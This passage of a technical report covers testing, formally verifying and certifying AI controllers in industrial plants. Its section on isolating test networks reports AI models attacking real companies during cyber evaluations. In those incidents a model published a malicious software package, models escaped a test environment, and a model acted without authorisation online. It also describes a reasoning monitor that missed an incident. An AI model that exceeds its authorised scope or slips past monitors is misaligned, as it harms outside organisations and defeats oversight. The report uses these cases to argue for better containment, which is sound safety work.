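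A red team can rarely carry out attacks on a live plant, because a successful one could stop production, break equipment or injure someone, and even an unsuccessful one could crash an old controller. Even for their table-top factory, Lenz and colleagues only simulated the attacks that changed the running times of the furnace and mill, because the same commands could have damaged the physical model. On a live site, a red team usually has to limit itself to reviewing settings, listening to network traffic and testing the office side of the boundary, and save the damaging steps for a testbed.

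The test should measure whether the detector notices an attack and how long it takes to contain it. Thapa and colleagues count the time from the start of an incident until staff have confirmed that the danger is contained. Suppose a detector reacts in 2 minutes, an operator takes 10 to check the alarm, finding someone authorized to disconnect the AI takes 15, and disconnecting it takes 5. The total is 32 minutes, twice as long as the fastest AI attack in Booz Allen's laboratory, and a faster detector could save at most 2 of those minutes.

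### Isolating the test network

An attack test can reach real systems if the test network is connected to the outside. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional network. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open.

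In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

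Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident and searching about 481 million records. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs of a real network, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the network was simulated.

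Telling an AI that it is in a simulation is therefore no substitute for isolating it, and may make it more willing to attack whatever it can reach. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. None of its accounts of them mentions industrial equipment, but a plant could easily make the same mistake. Engineers often copy a plant's network addresses and passwords into a testbed to make it realistic. If someone leaves a maintenance cable connected between the testbed and the plant, a command meant for the test pump could start the real one.

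Isolation that depends on software can also fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A testbed for attacks on controllers should therefore have no cable or radio link to the plant or the internet. Before each run, testers should try to connect from the test machines to an outside address and to a plant controller, and cancel the run if either attempt succeeds. They should also use separate passwords, state which systems the AI may attack, and monitor the traffic live.

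Some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For tests on industrial equipment, a simulated internet would be less realistic but much safer.

### Why research results are hard to use in plants

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO argue that AI security researchers and plant operators work under different assumptions, a difference they call the research-practice mismatch. Researchers often test offline in a controlled environment, using models they can inspect and an attacker with defined limits. A plant runs continuously, offers few chances to test, and may depend on a supplier that won't reveal how its model works.

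The generator plan would soon face this problem. A published method might check the AI by examining its internal calculations, but the operator may have access only to the inputs and outputs. Another method might need frequent retraining, but the plant allows changes only twice a year. A third might block suspicious commands automatically, which is harmless when tested on recorded data but could stop a healthy generator in live operation.

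Good advice can also be too vague to carry out. A night shift told to "maintain human oversight" still doesn't know who may disconnect the AI, what evidence they need, or whom to call at the supplier. The researchers also point out that responsibility for approving updates and reporting incidents is often unclear, because safety, security and purchasing rules divide it differently. An operator can check whether its instructions are specific enough by running an exercise at three in the morning in which staff must disconnect the AI using only the written procedure.

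The argument is based on a qualitative review of 226 sources, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch makes a safeguard fail. It is still a good reason to include the plant's limits in the test plan from the start. Planners should rule out a method that needs access to the model's internals if the supplier won't provide that access.

### Retesting after a change

A passing test result applies only to the AI version and the plant that the operator tested. CISA and its partners want operators to keep validating AI after installation and to check updated models in simulation before using them. Which testing stage the operator returns to depends on what has changed.

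| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model with the same inputs | Replay, simulation, then shadow mode beside the old version |
| New sensor or recalibration | Lost-sensor tests, replay with adjusted readings, shadow mode |
| New controller software or network equipment | Virtual controller and hardware-in-the-loop tests |
| New type of generator or a different way of running it | All stages |
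| More authority for the AI | Simulation onwards, including a new red-team test |

The operator should compare individual cases as well as totals. If the old model caught 14 of 20 recorded breakdowns and the new one catches 15, the new one may have gained four but lost three that the old one caught. If those three were the most dangerous kind, the operator should reject the update. The operator should also keep some recorded breakdowns out of every round of training and tuning, because developers who see the same test repeatedly can end up fitting the model to it.

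Updates to a supplier's language model need the same testing, because a new version can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. A plant can't assume that the next update will also be an improvement. Its contract with the supplier should require notice of updates and allow it to keep the old version until testing is complete.

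The simulator needs retesting too. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) proposes continuously checking whether a twin still matches the system it represents. If the operator replaces the generators' cooling fans, the real bearings may run 4°C cooler than the simulated ones. An updated AI could then pass every simulated test and still misjudge the real machines, so the operator has to correct the twin before using it to approve the AI. Lademann and colleagues warn that retraining after such a change generally requires a new search for suitable training settings, a cost that estimates of an AI's savings should include.

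## What test hours and mathematical proofs can establish

A year without a dangerous failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An AI controller that averages three such failures a year still has about a 5% chance of running for a year without one. Plants can support stronger claims with more test hours or with mathematical proof. Testing measures how often a system fails under test conditions, and testers don't need to know how the system works. A proof covers every input in a chosen range, but only for a mathematical model of the system.

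### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

Testers choose a confidence level C, often 95%. They then rule out every rate that would have produced at least one failure with probability C or more:

1 − e^(−λT) ≥ C, which means λ ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ T

After T hours without a failure, they can therefore claim:

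failure rate ≤ −ln(1 − C) ÷ T

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the limit is 3 divided by the number of hours.

| Rate to show (per hour) | Hours without failure | One unit | 200 units in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 1.7 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 17 years |

Even the least strict of the four safety integrity levels requires a protective function that works continuously to have a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

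A 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail during the test 95% of the time, so about one in 20 such systems would pass by luck. It doesn't mean that the true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

If one failure occurs in T hours of testing, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3.0 ÷ T to 4.7 ÷ T per hour, and showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 54 years of testing in total instead of 34. These figures apply only if the engineers leave the fault in place, because fixing it creates a new system with no test hours.

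### Where learned systems break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that test conditions match real ones, and that nobody changes the system. Ordinary control software doesn't always meet these conditions, but a learned model can violate all three.

Drift makes the failure rate rise over time, so a first year without failures is weak evidence about the third year. Test conditions often differ from real ones because trials are short, like the spring heating trial in Madrid. An AI controller can also change the conditions it operates under, for instance by running the plant closer to a limit than anyone did before.

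Retraining weakens the calculation most. With daily retraining, as in the cooling trials, each version has at most 24 hours of operation. If only those hours count, the bound for one version is 3 ÷ 24, or one failure every eight hours. Successive versions are probably similar, so the earlier hours count for something, but engineers have to judge how much because the formula doesn't cover this. A plant can freeze the model to collect test hours, but this increases drift.

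The formula also doesn't apply to attacks, because it holds only when inputs that cause failures turn up by chance. An intruder searches for those inputs, even if they are one in a billion.

### The classic arguments against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 set out these limits for conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

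Reliability growth models are one possible shortcut. They predict future failures from how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

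The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even a very long test can miss such joint failures. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, yet joint failures would be hundreds of times more common than if the versions failed independently. There is even less reason to assume that neural networks trained on the same records fail independently, because a situation missing from the records could make all of them fail.

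In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence, including structural models and good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but still falls well short of the highest targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the work.

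*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the strictest safety level but states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

These arguments are strongest for targets such as 10⁻⁹. Many plants can set a much less strict target for the AI itself because a separate safety system backs it up. Supporting a claim of one dangerous request per 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months.

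### More units, prior evidence and rare conditions

Running many units in parallel shortens the calendar time, as the table shows. Two hundred waterworks running the same frozen model can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per site in 1.7 years. At exactly that rate, though, the group would have a failure about every seven months. The hours count fully only if the sites fail independently, but a heatwave or a faulty update could affect all of them at once.

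Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can work for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. For a program that makes one decision an hour and takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculated that meeting the same 10⁻⁹ target would take 31.7 years of testing. A thousand computers could do this in 12 days, or about five weeks for 95% confidence. An AI that chooses hourly setpoints could be tested this way on a simulated plant. The result would hold only for the simulation, however, and five years of records can't supply ten billion different hours of weather, demand and faults.

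Prior evidence means whatever the assessor knew before the test. Without any, past success supports only a modest prediction. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving another t hours after T failure-free hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T ÷ (T + t)

After one good year, the chance of a second is 50% and the chance of ten more is 9%.

Suppose instead that design reviews and experience with similar controllers make an assessor 90% sure that the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, with a 10% chance that something is wrong and the rate is 10⁻³. A controller with the higher rate would run for 3,000 hours without failing only 5% of the time, so a clean four-month test cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. The test is now very useful, but the 10⁻⁶ figure came from the reviews and past experience. If that figure was wrong about what a good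 controller achieves, the test wouldn't reveal it.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to use prior evidence that suits AI. It pairs a complex system with one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If tests show that the complex part fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor has a 1% doubt that the simple part is perfect, then the pair fails on at most:

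0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one demand in 100,000

The multiplication is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two parts are unrelated. It also covers only design faults, so a failure such as a stuck valve needs a separate calculation.

Testers can also create rare conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them. Suppose the hilltop tank's controller is at risk only when the power fails during the morning peak, which happens about once in 1,000 hours:

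failure rate = rate of the condition × chance of failure when it occurs

10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³

About 3,000 simulated power cuts without a failure would establish the second factor, the probability of failure during a power cut, at 95% confidence. At an hour each, these tests would take four months instead of 340 years. The shorter test is enough only if we know how often power cuts occur and the AI is safe the rest of the time. Four months of ordinary operation without a failure would show only that other failures happen at most once in 1,000 hours, so the claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour needs some other argument for ordinary operation.

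A test that contains too many rare events also gives the wrong overall failure rate unless testers correct for it. If half the simulated runs include a condition that occurs in one real run in 1,000, each failure in those runs should count as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. Software that searches for the worst case finds faults faster, but it gives no failure rate unless testers know how likely each case is in real use.

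### Proving a property of a neural network

Formal verification can cover an unlimited number of inputs at once. Engineers state a property, such as "for every level between three and five metres, the requested pump speed is at most 90%". A tool then calculates limits on the network's output over that whole range.

A neural network consists of many small calculations. A typical one multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Take ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1:

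2x₁ is between 0 and 2

−x₂ is between −1 and 0

2x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 2

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is between 0 and 2

Four lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. The resulting bounds of 0 and 2 are exact because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) produce those values.

The limits usually become too wide when several such calculations share an input. Consider:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁)

Each term is between 0 and 2, so the simple method puts y between −2 and 2. In fact y is always between −1 and 0. The estimated range is too wide because the method allows x₁ to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. A tool using this method couldn't prove that y stays below 0.6, although it always does.

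The tool can prove the property by dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts, because the first term can then exceed the second by at most 0.5 in each part. But dividing each of 12 inputs into four parts gives almost 17 million cases. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools combine selective splitting with tighter limits that account for how the output depends on each input. A tool can prove the property, find an input that breaks it, or run out of time.

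### Carrying the limits through the plant

To get from a limit on pump speed to a limit on the water level, the tool has to feed the network's possible outputs into a model of the tank, then feed the possible levels back into the network.

Suppose the network sets the pump's flow once an hour. At a level of 3.8 metres it requests 120 cubic metres an hour, and the request falls steadily to 80 at 4.2 metres. The town draws between 80 and 120, and the tank's floor area is 500 square metres. Starting from anywhere between 3.8 and 4.2 metres, the simplest calculation gives:

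largest rise = (120 − 80) ÷ 500 = 0.08 metres

largest fall = (80 − 120) ÷ 500 = −0.08 metres

level after one hour = between 3.72 and 4.28 metres

The range has grown and will keep growing at each step until the tool can no longer rule out an overflow. The calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the fullest tank with the highest flow, although the network requests the lowest flow when the tank is full. A better tool tracks how the requested flow depends on the level. At 4.2 metres the pump delivers 80 and the town draws at least 80, so the level can't rise. The same reasoning shows that the level can't fall at 3.8 metres. Any level that starts in the range therefore stays in it as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

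Most published proofs for controllers are weaker than this because they cover a fixed number of steps.

### Results of the 2026 competitions

Two yearly competitions track progress. VNN-COMP mainly tests networks on their own, while a category of ARCH-COMP tests networks that control a simulated physical system.

In July 2026, the winner of VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The second-place tool, which two researchers had built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on selected tasks and gives network size as the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

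| Task | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety of nine simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

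The aircraft and grid tasks are the closest to industrial use. Collins Aerospace supplied the aircraft task, which includes checking that small changes in the sensor readings do not change the predicted life too much. The grid task checks whether a neural network's proposed settings for a power grid stay close enough to the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Seven tools solved every aircraft problem, so verifying a maintenance model of this size is now practical.

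Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was easier to verify than a transformer with less than a thousandth as many parameters, partly because some of the larger network's properties allow only one pixel of the image to change.

The overall 94% also makes the field look stronger than it is. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner's share falls to 91% without them. Tasks entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for them, which favours tasks that many tools can handle.

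The tools themselves can be wrong. One gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, but the task's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get the same score. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that separate software can check. Until then, a plant could require two unrelated tools to agree.

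Closed-loop problems are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 systems, including pendulums, a drone and a car's cruise control. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The systems gave 23 problems, counting variants separately, and the tools together settled 21 in full. They solved one more, a pole balanced on a moving cart, only for a smaller range of starting positions. None of the tools solved the remaining one, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, although simulations suggest that its controller is safe.

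None of the 12 systems is a waterworks, refinery or power plant. Their networks have at most 12 inputs, while the cooling controller described earlier used 50 measurements and ten networks. All but one of the problems cover at most 50 control decisions, or about four hours for a controller that acts every five minutes.

The training method can make a controller easier to verify. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary robot controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on ranges of states instead of single points. Plant operators who want a proof should therefore ask for it before developers train the controller.

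### When the plant differs from the model

A property that has been proved can still fail in the plant if the plant differs from the description used in the proof. In the tank example, the proof assumes that the town draws no more than 120 cubic metres an hour. If a main bursts and the outflow reaches 300 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by at least 0.36 metres in the first hour, even though the neural network and the proof are unchanged.

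Small modelling details can reverse a verification result. Three tools in ARCH-COMP verified a pendulum controller, assuming it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that model the same neural network breaks the requirement. Both results are correct because the tools analysed different systems. A plant whose communications network sometimes delays a command by a second may not match either model.

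The model of the plant can also be an approximation. In the drone task, the "drone" is a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations of motion, so the proof of stability applies to the imitation. The designers of the power-grid task acknowledge that their variations in demand don't exactly follow physical laws. The arithmetic can differ too, because many tools assume exact numbers but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues found that a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network.

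Engineers can allow for some of this by proving the property for a whole range of plants, such as any outflow from 60 to 150 cubic metres an hour. A wider range makes the proof more useful but harder to obtain, and the property may not hold across all of it. They can then use test hours to estimate how often the real plant leaves the range, and a run-time monitor to react when it does. Estimating this frequency is often easier than testing the controller directly, because outflow can be measured continuously, while dangerous failures are rare.

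Proofs have a clear advantage over test hours when engineers retrain a model. The old proof no longer applies and the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero, but a computer can attempt a new proof in minutes or hours.

### Language models

No current method can prove that a full-sized language model gives safe advice. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP use the same basic design as language models, but they have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 13 billion parameters is about 170,000 times as large. The designers had simplified even these small networks, and the properties to be proved covered only changes of up to 1 part in 255 to each colour value in an image.

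The competition's sentence task comes closer to language, but the proof covers only a small network that classifies a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the network, which has about 4,000 parameters, sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated rewordings, and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The proof must show that the network puts every point in the box into the right class.

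α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. The disproved cases are less alarming than they look, since a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proved cases are also limited, because a new rewording could fall outside the box.

The main obstacle to a proof is stating the property to be proved, and larger computers wouldn't remove it. "The pump speed is at most 90%" is a condition on a number, but nobody has a formula for "the answer doesn't mislead the operator", which depends on what the operator knows, what the plant is doing and what the words mean.

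Engineers can still prove that, whatever text a language model writes, fixed limits around it will hold, such as a PLC's rule against setpoints outside three to five metres. If the model chooses 4.6 metres, the proof can't show that this was the right setpoint.

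## Functional safety certification

A company that sells a protective system has to convince outsiders that the system will work when needed. For electronic and programmable equipment, it usually does this under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety. An independent assessor checks how reliable the equipment is and how its engineers specified, designed and tested it. Test hours and proofs can be part of the evidence, but the assessor needs much more.

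IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that manufacturers use the standard to develop and certify products. Process plants use a related standard, IEC 61511, to combine those products into a complete safety instrumented system.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

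The work starts with a hazard analysis. People who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance go through it section by section and ask what could go wrong, how often, and how bad the result would be. They might find that the outlet valve of a pressurised tank can close unexpectedly, so that the pressure rises until the tank bursts.

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank exceeds its design limit once every 5 years, and the company will accept this only once every 10,000 years. The protective systems therefore have to stop all but one in 2,000 of these events:

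required risk reduction = (1 ÷ 5) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 2,000

Suppose a mechanical relief valve fails to open one time in 20. An electronic trip that shuts off the inflow has to provide the rest:

2,000 ÷ 20 = 100

highest acceptable chance that the trip fails = 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01

The table converts this number into a safety integrity level (SIL). The middle column applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column to those that act more often or continuously.

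| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The result, 0.01, is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Engineers choose the stricter level in such cases, so the trip has to meet SIL 2. The relief valve gets no level because it contains no electronics. Without the valve, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

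As in the earlier toxic tank example, an AI optimiser that runs closer to the limit makes the protection act more often. If the pressure exceeds the limit every 2 years instead of every 5, the required risk reduction rises to 5,000 and the trip may fail only once in 250 demands (0.004). That is still SIL 2, but a trip that only just met the old requirement is no longer good enough. The company also can't claim much credit for an AI that prevents pressure rises. Lundteigen credits the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold risk reduction, because a larger claim would treat it as an uncertified safety function.

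### Design rules and assessment

Sensors and valves wear out at rates that engineers can measure. A design mistake causes what safety engineers call a systematic failure. For example, a program that misses a gas alarm under one combination of inputs will miss it every time that combination occurs. Nobody can reliably estimate the rate of such failures in advance, so IEC 61508 also contains rules for how people work, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

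The standard gives many design techniques one of five grades: mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation or not recommended. For example, it highly recommends automated checks of error-prone code at SIL 3 and 4 but makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one graded "not recommended", has to justify the decision.

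Suppliers turn these rules into manuals for their customers. The manual for one of ABB's safety controllers bans loops in safety programs written in Structured Text, the language of the pump program shown earlier. It allows another language, which describes a process as a sequence of steps, only up to SIL 2.

An independent team then carries out a functional safety assessment. It reads selected documents, questions the engineers and looks for anything they have missed. According to Lundteigen, the visit typically lasts one or two days, after a few days of preparation, so the assessors can only make spot checks. Under IEC 61511, plants must have an assessment before start-up and repeat it at regular intervals, for example every five years.

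The plant also has to keep checking that the equipment is as reliable as the design assumed. For a simple device that staff test regularly, engineers use this approximation:

chance of failing when needed ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

If the trip has two hidden failures per million hours and staff test it once a year (8,760 hours), the chance that it fails when needed is about 0.009, just within the limit of 0.01. If maintenance records later show three failures per million hours, the chance rises to 0.013. Testing every six months would then reduce it to less than 0.007.

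Repeated testing works for valves because each test can reveal a stuck valve, which staff then repair. But a learned model that misjudges a rare situation will pass any test that doesn't include that situation, however often staff repeat the test.

### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the advice on AI in IEC 61508. The standard has no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all.

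A developer can try to justify an exception to the grading, so it is not a ban. The entry is narrower than either summary suggests, because it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system and predates the widespread use of modern neural networks. The bigger obstacle is the rest of the standard, which assumes engineers can specify in advance exactly what the software should do.

A specification for a chlorine store at a water works might be "close the valve within two seconds of the gas reading passing the limit". An engineer can trace that sentence to particular lines of code and test each one. A camera that stops a metal press when a hand comes near is much harder to specify, because nobody can define a hand as a list of pixel values. Developers instead train a model on thousands of labelled pictures, which take the place of the specification, but nobody can show that the pictures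 are complete.

Lundteigen names four properties that are hard to demonstrate for such a model: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, that raises similar problems. The draft says testers can't tell how much of a trained model's behaviour their tests have covered, because they can't analyse the model's structure. It also says it is difficult to confirm that the model has learned the intended function, rather than one that only gives the same answers on the training data.

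The proof tools described earlier partly address the first objection, but they require a property that someone can write down. For the camera, this again raises the problem of defining a hand.

The railway draft adds no new requirements. It would apply the existing rules to the ordinary software around a model, including the program that trains it, and add further checks for the trained part. Under the draft, developers who use AI tools to help write software should record which version of the model they used. Otherwise, nobody could reproduce the result after a supplier changed its online tool.

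People who expect the rules to change have some precedent. When PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers didn't want them in protective systems. They said software was harder to understand than wired relays, easier to alter by accident, and able to hide faults for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those objections, and programmable safety controllers are now normal.

The comparison with PLCs is limited because an engineer can read a PLC program line by line, but reading the weights of a neural network reveals very little. PLCs became acceptable partly because people agreed to write simple programs for them. A small learned model might be accepted in the same way, but a large model that is useful because it is complex probably won't be.

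*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined the functional safety standard for cars and proposed separate requirements for functions that engineers can specify and those they can't. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, not for a whole system from sensor to action.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The main international guidance on the problem came out in January 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three arrangements:

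- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to stop a press
- conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, such as an ordinary pressure trip on a tank run by an optimiser
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a language model that writes its code

The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI into six usage levels by how it could affect safety. The table gives examples of these levels at a water works.

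| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act automatically on its output | A network decides when to close the chlorine valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make it act | A model checks whether the gas detector is healthy |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that acts automatically | A language model writes the shut-off program |
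| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't act automatically | A language model writes the program for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | An optimiser changes how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Outside, and unable to affect it | A maintenance model reads data through a one-way link |

Most of the closed-loop AI described so far would be at level C. Level B1 covers safety code written by a language model, even though no AI is running in the plant. The CISA guidance leaves this case unclear.

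The report also divides AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can meet existing safety standards in full. In Class II, they can't, but extra design and testing methods can compensate. In Class III, no known methods are enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The software library that multiplies the numbers in a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

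The report bases its advice on both scales. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II needs a suitable set of additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, nobody yet knows a suitable set, according to the report. At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes, because the separation protects the safety function whatever the AI does.

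Much therefore depends on whether a model is in Class II or Class III, and the report leaves room for judgement. A network with a few hundred parameters seems a good candidate for Class II if a tool can prove that it has the required property. A full-sized language model that decides when to shut down a process would almost certainly be in Class III. Many industrial models fall between these two examples, and a manufacturer has an incentive to choose Class II.

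The classification table doesn't include SILs, so a SIL 1 warning and a SIL 3 shutdown can have the same entry. It also restricts learning during use to level D. An optimiser at level C would have to stay fixed between approved updates, which conflicts with the daily retraining used in Google and Trane's cooling trials.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the report doesn't properly cover controllers that adapt. One of Ladkin's examples is an MD-11 airliner that NASA fitted with a neural network in the 1990s. The pilots used the normal controls, and the network translated their inputs into engine thrust, so the aircraft could fly without its control surfaces. The network kept learning during flight.

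Ladkin quotes the report as dividing AI into a store of knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that consults it. This division doesn't fit a controller like NASA's, in which the neural network itself gives the commands. The objection is weaker against the published text, which instead separates a model's structure from its trained parameters. That description fits a neural controller reasonably well, but the classification table still does not cover a safety controller that keeps learning.

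The report is voluntary guidance. Nemko, a certification company, describes it as a foundation for later standards. It may still carry weight in court because, as Ladkin notes, courts treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice even when they are not mandatory.

### The planned successor, TS 22440

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would contain actual requirements. ISO/IEC at first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 it ended that project and registered part 1 as a new one. The specification now has three parts.

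Part 1 contains the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, they cover the properties, risks, development processes, methods and system designs for the same three arrangements as TR 5469. Companies would use them alongside existing standards such as IEC 61508. Part 2 gives guidance and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, will discuss how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 contains worked examples, which BSI describes as covering the same subjects.

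By spring 2026, Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage, at which national standards bodies could still ask for changes. The vote or comment period closed on 10 April according to IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* and on 11 April according to ISO/IEC. In July, Lundteigen described work on a formal standard as still in progress.

The public summaries list topics but no acceptance criteria, so a manufacturer can't yet tell from them how much training data, testing or proof a SIL 2 claim would need.

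### Safety cases

Where no detailed rules exist, a developer has to argue that the evidence is good enough. A safety case is a written argument that links evidence to a claim about safety. TR 5469 suggests presenting the overall argument for accepting an AI system in a document of this kind, which it calls an assurance case.

Suppose a company wants to add an AI optimiser to the pressurised tank. It claims that, even with the optimiser, the tank will go over its limit without being stopped at most once in 10,000 years.

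| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure exceeds the limit at most once in 5 years | One year of AI control without such an event | The year may have been lucky |
| The relief valve fails at most once in 20 demands | Inspection records | The records may come from a cleaner process |
| The trip fails at most once in 100 demands | Failure data and yearly tests | The tests may not include the valve it closes |
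| The AI can't disable the trip | Wiring drawings and blocked attempts to write to it | A later update may add a connection |
| The valve and the trip fail independently | Separate equipment | The same crew may maintain both |

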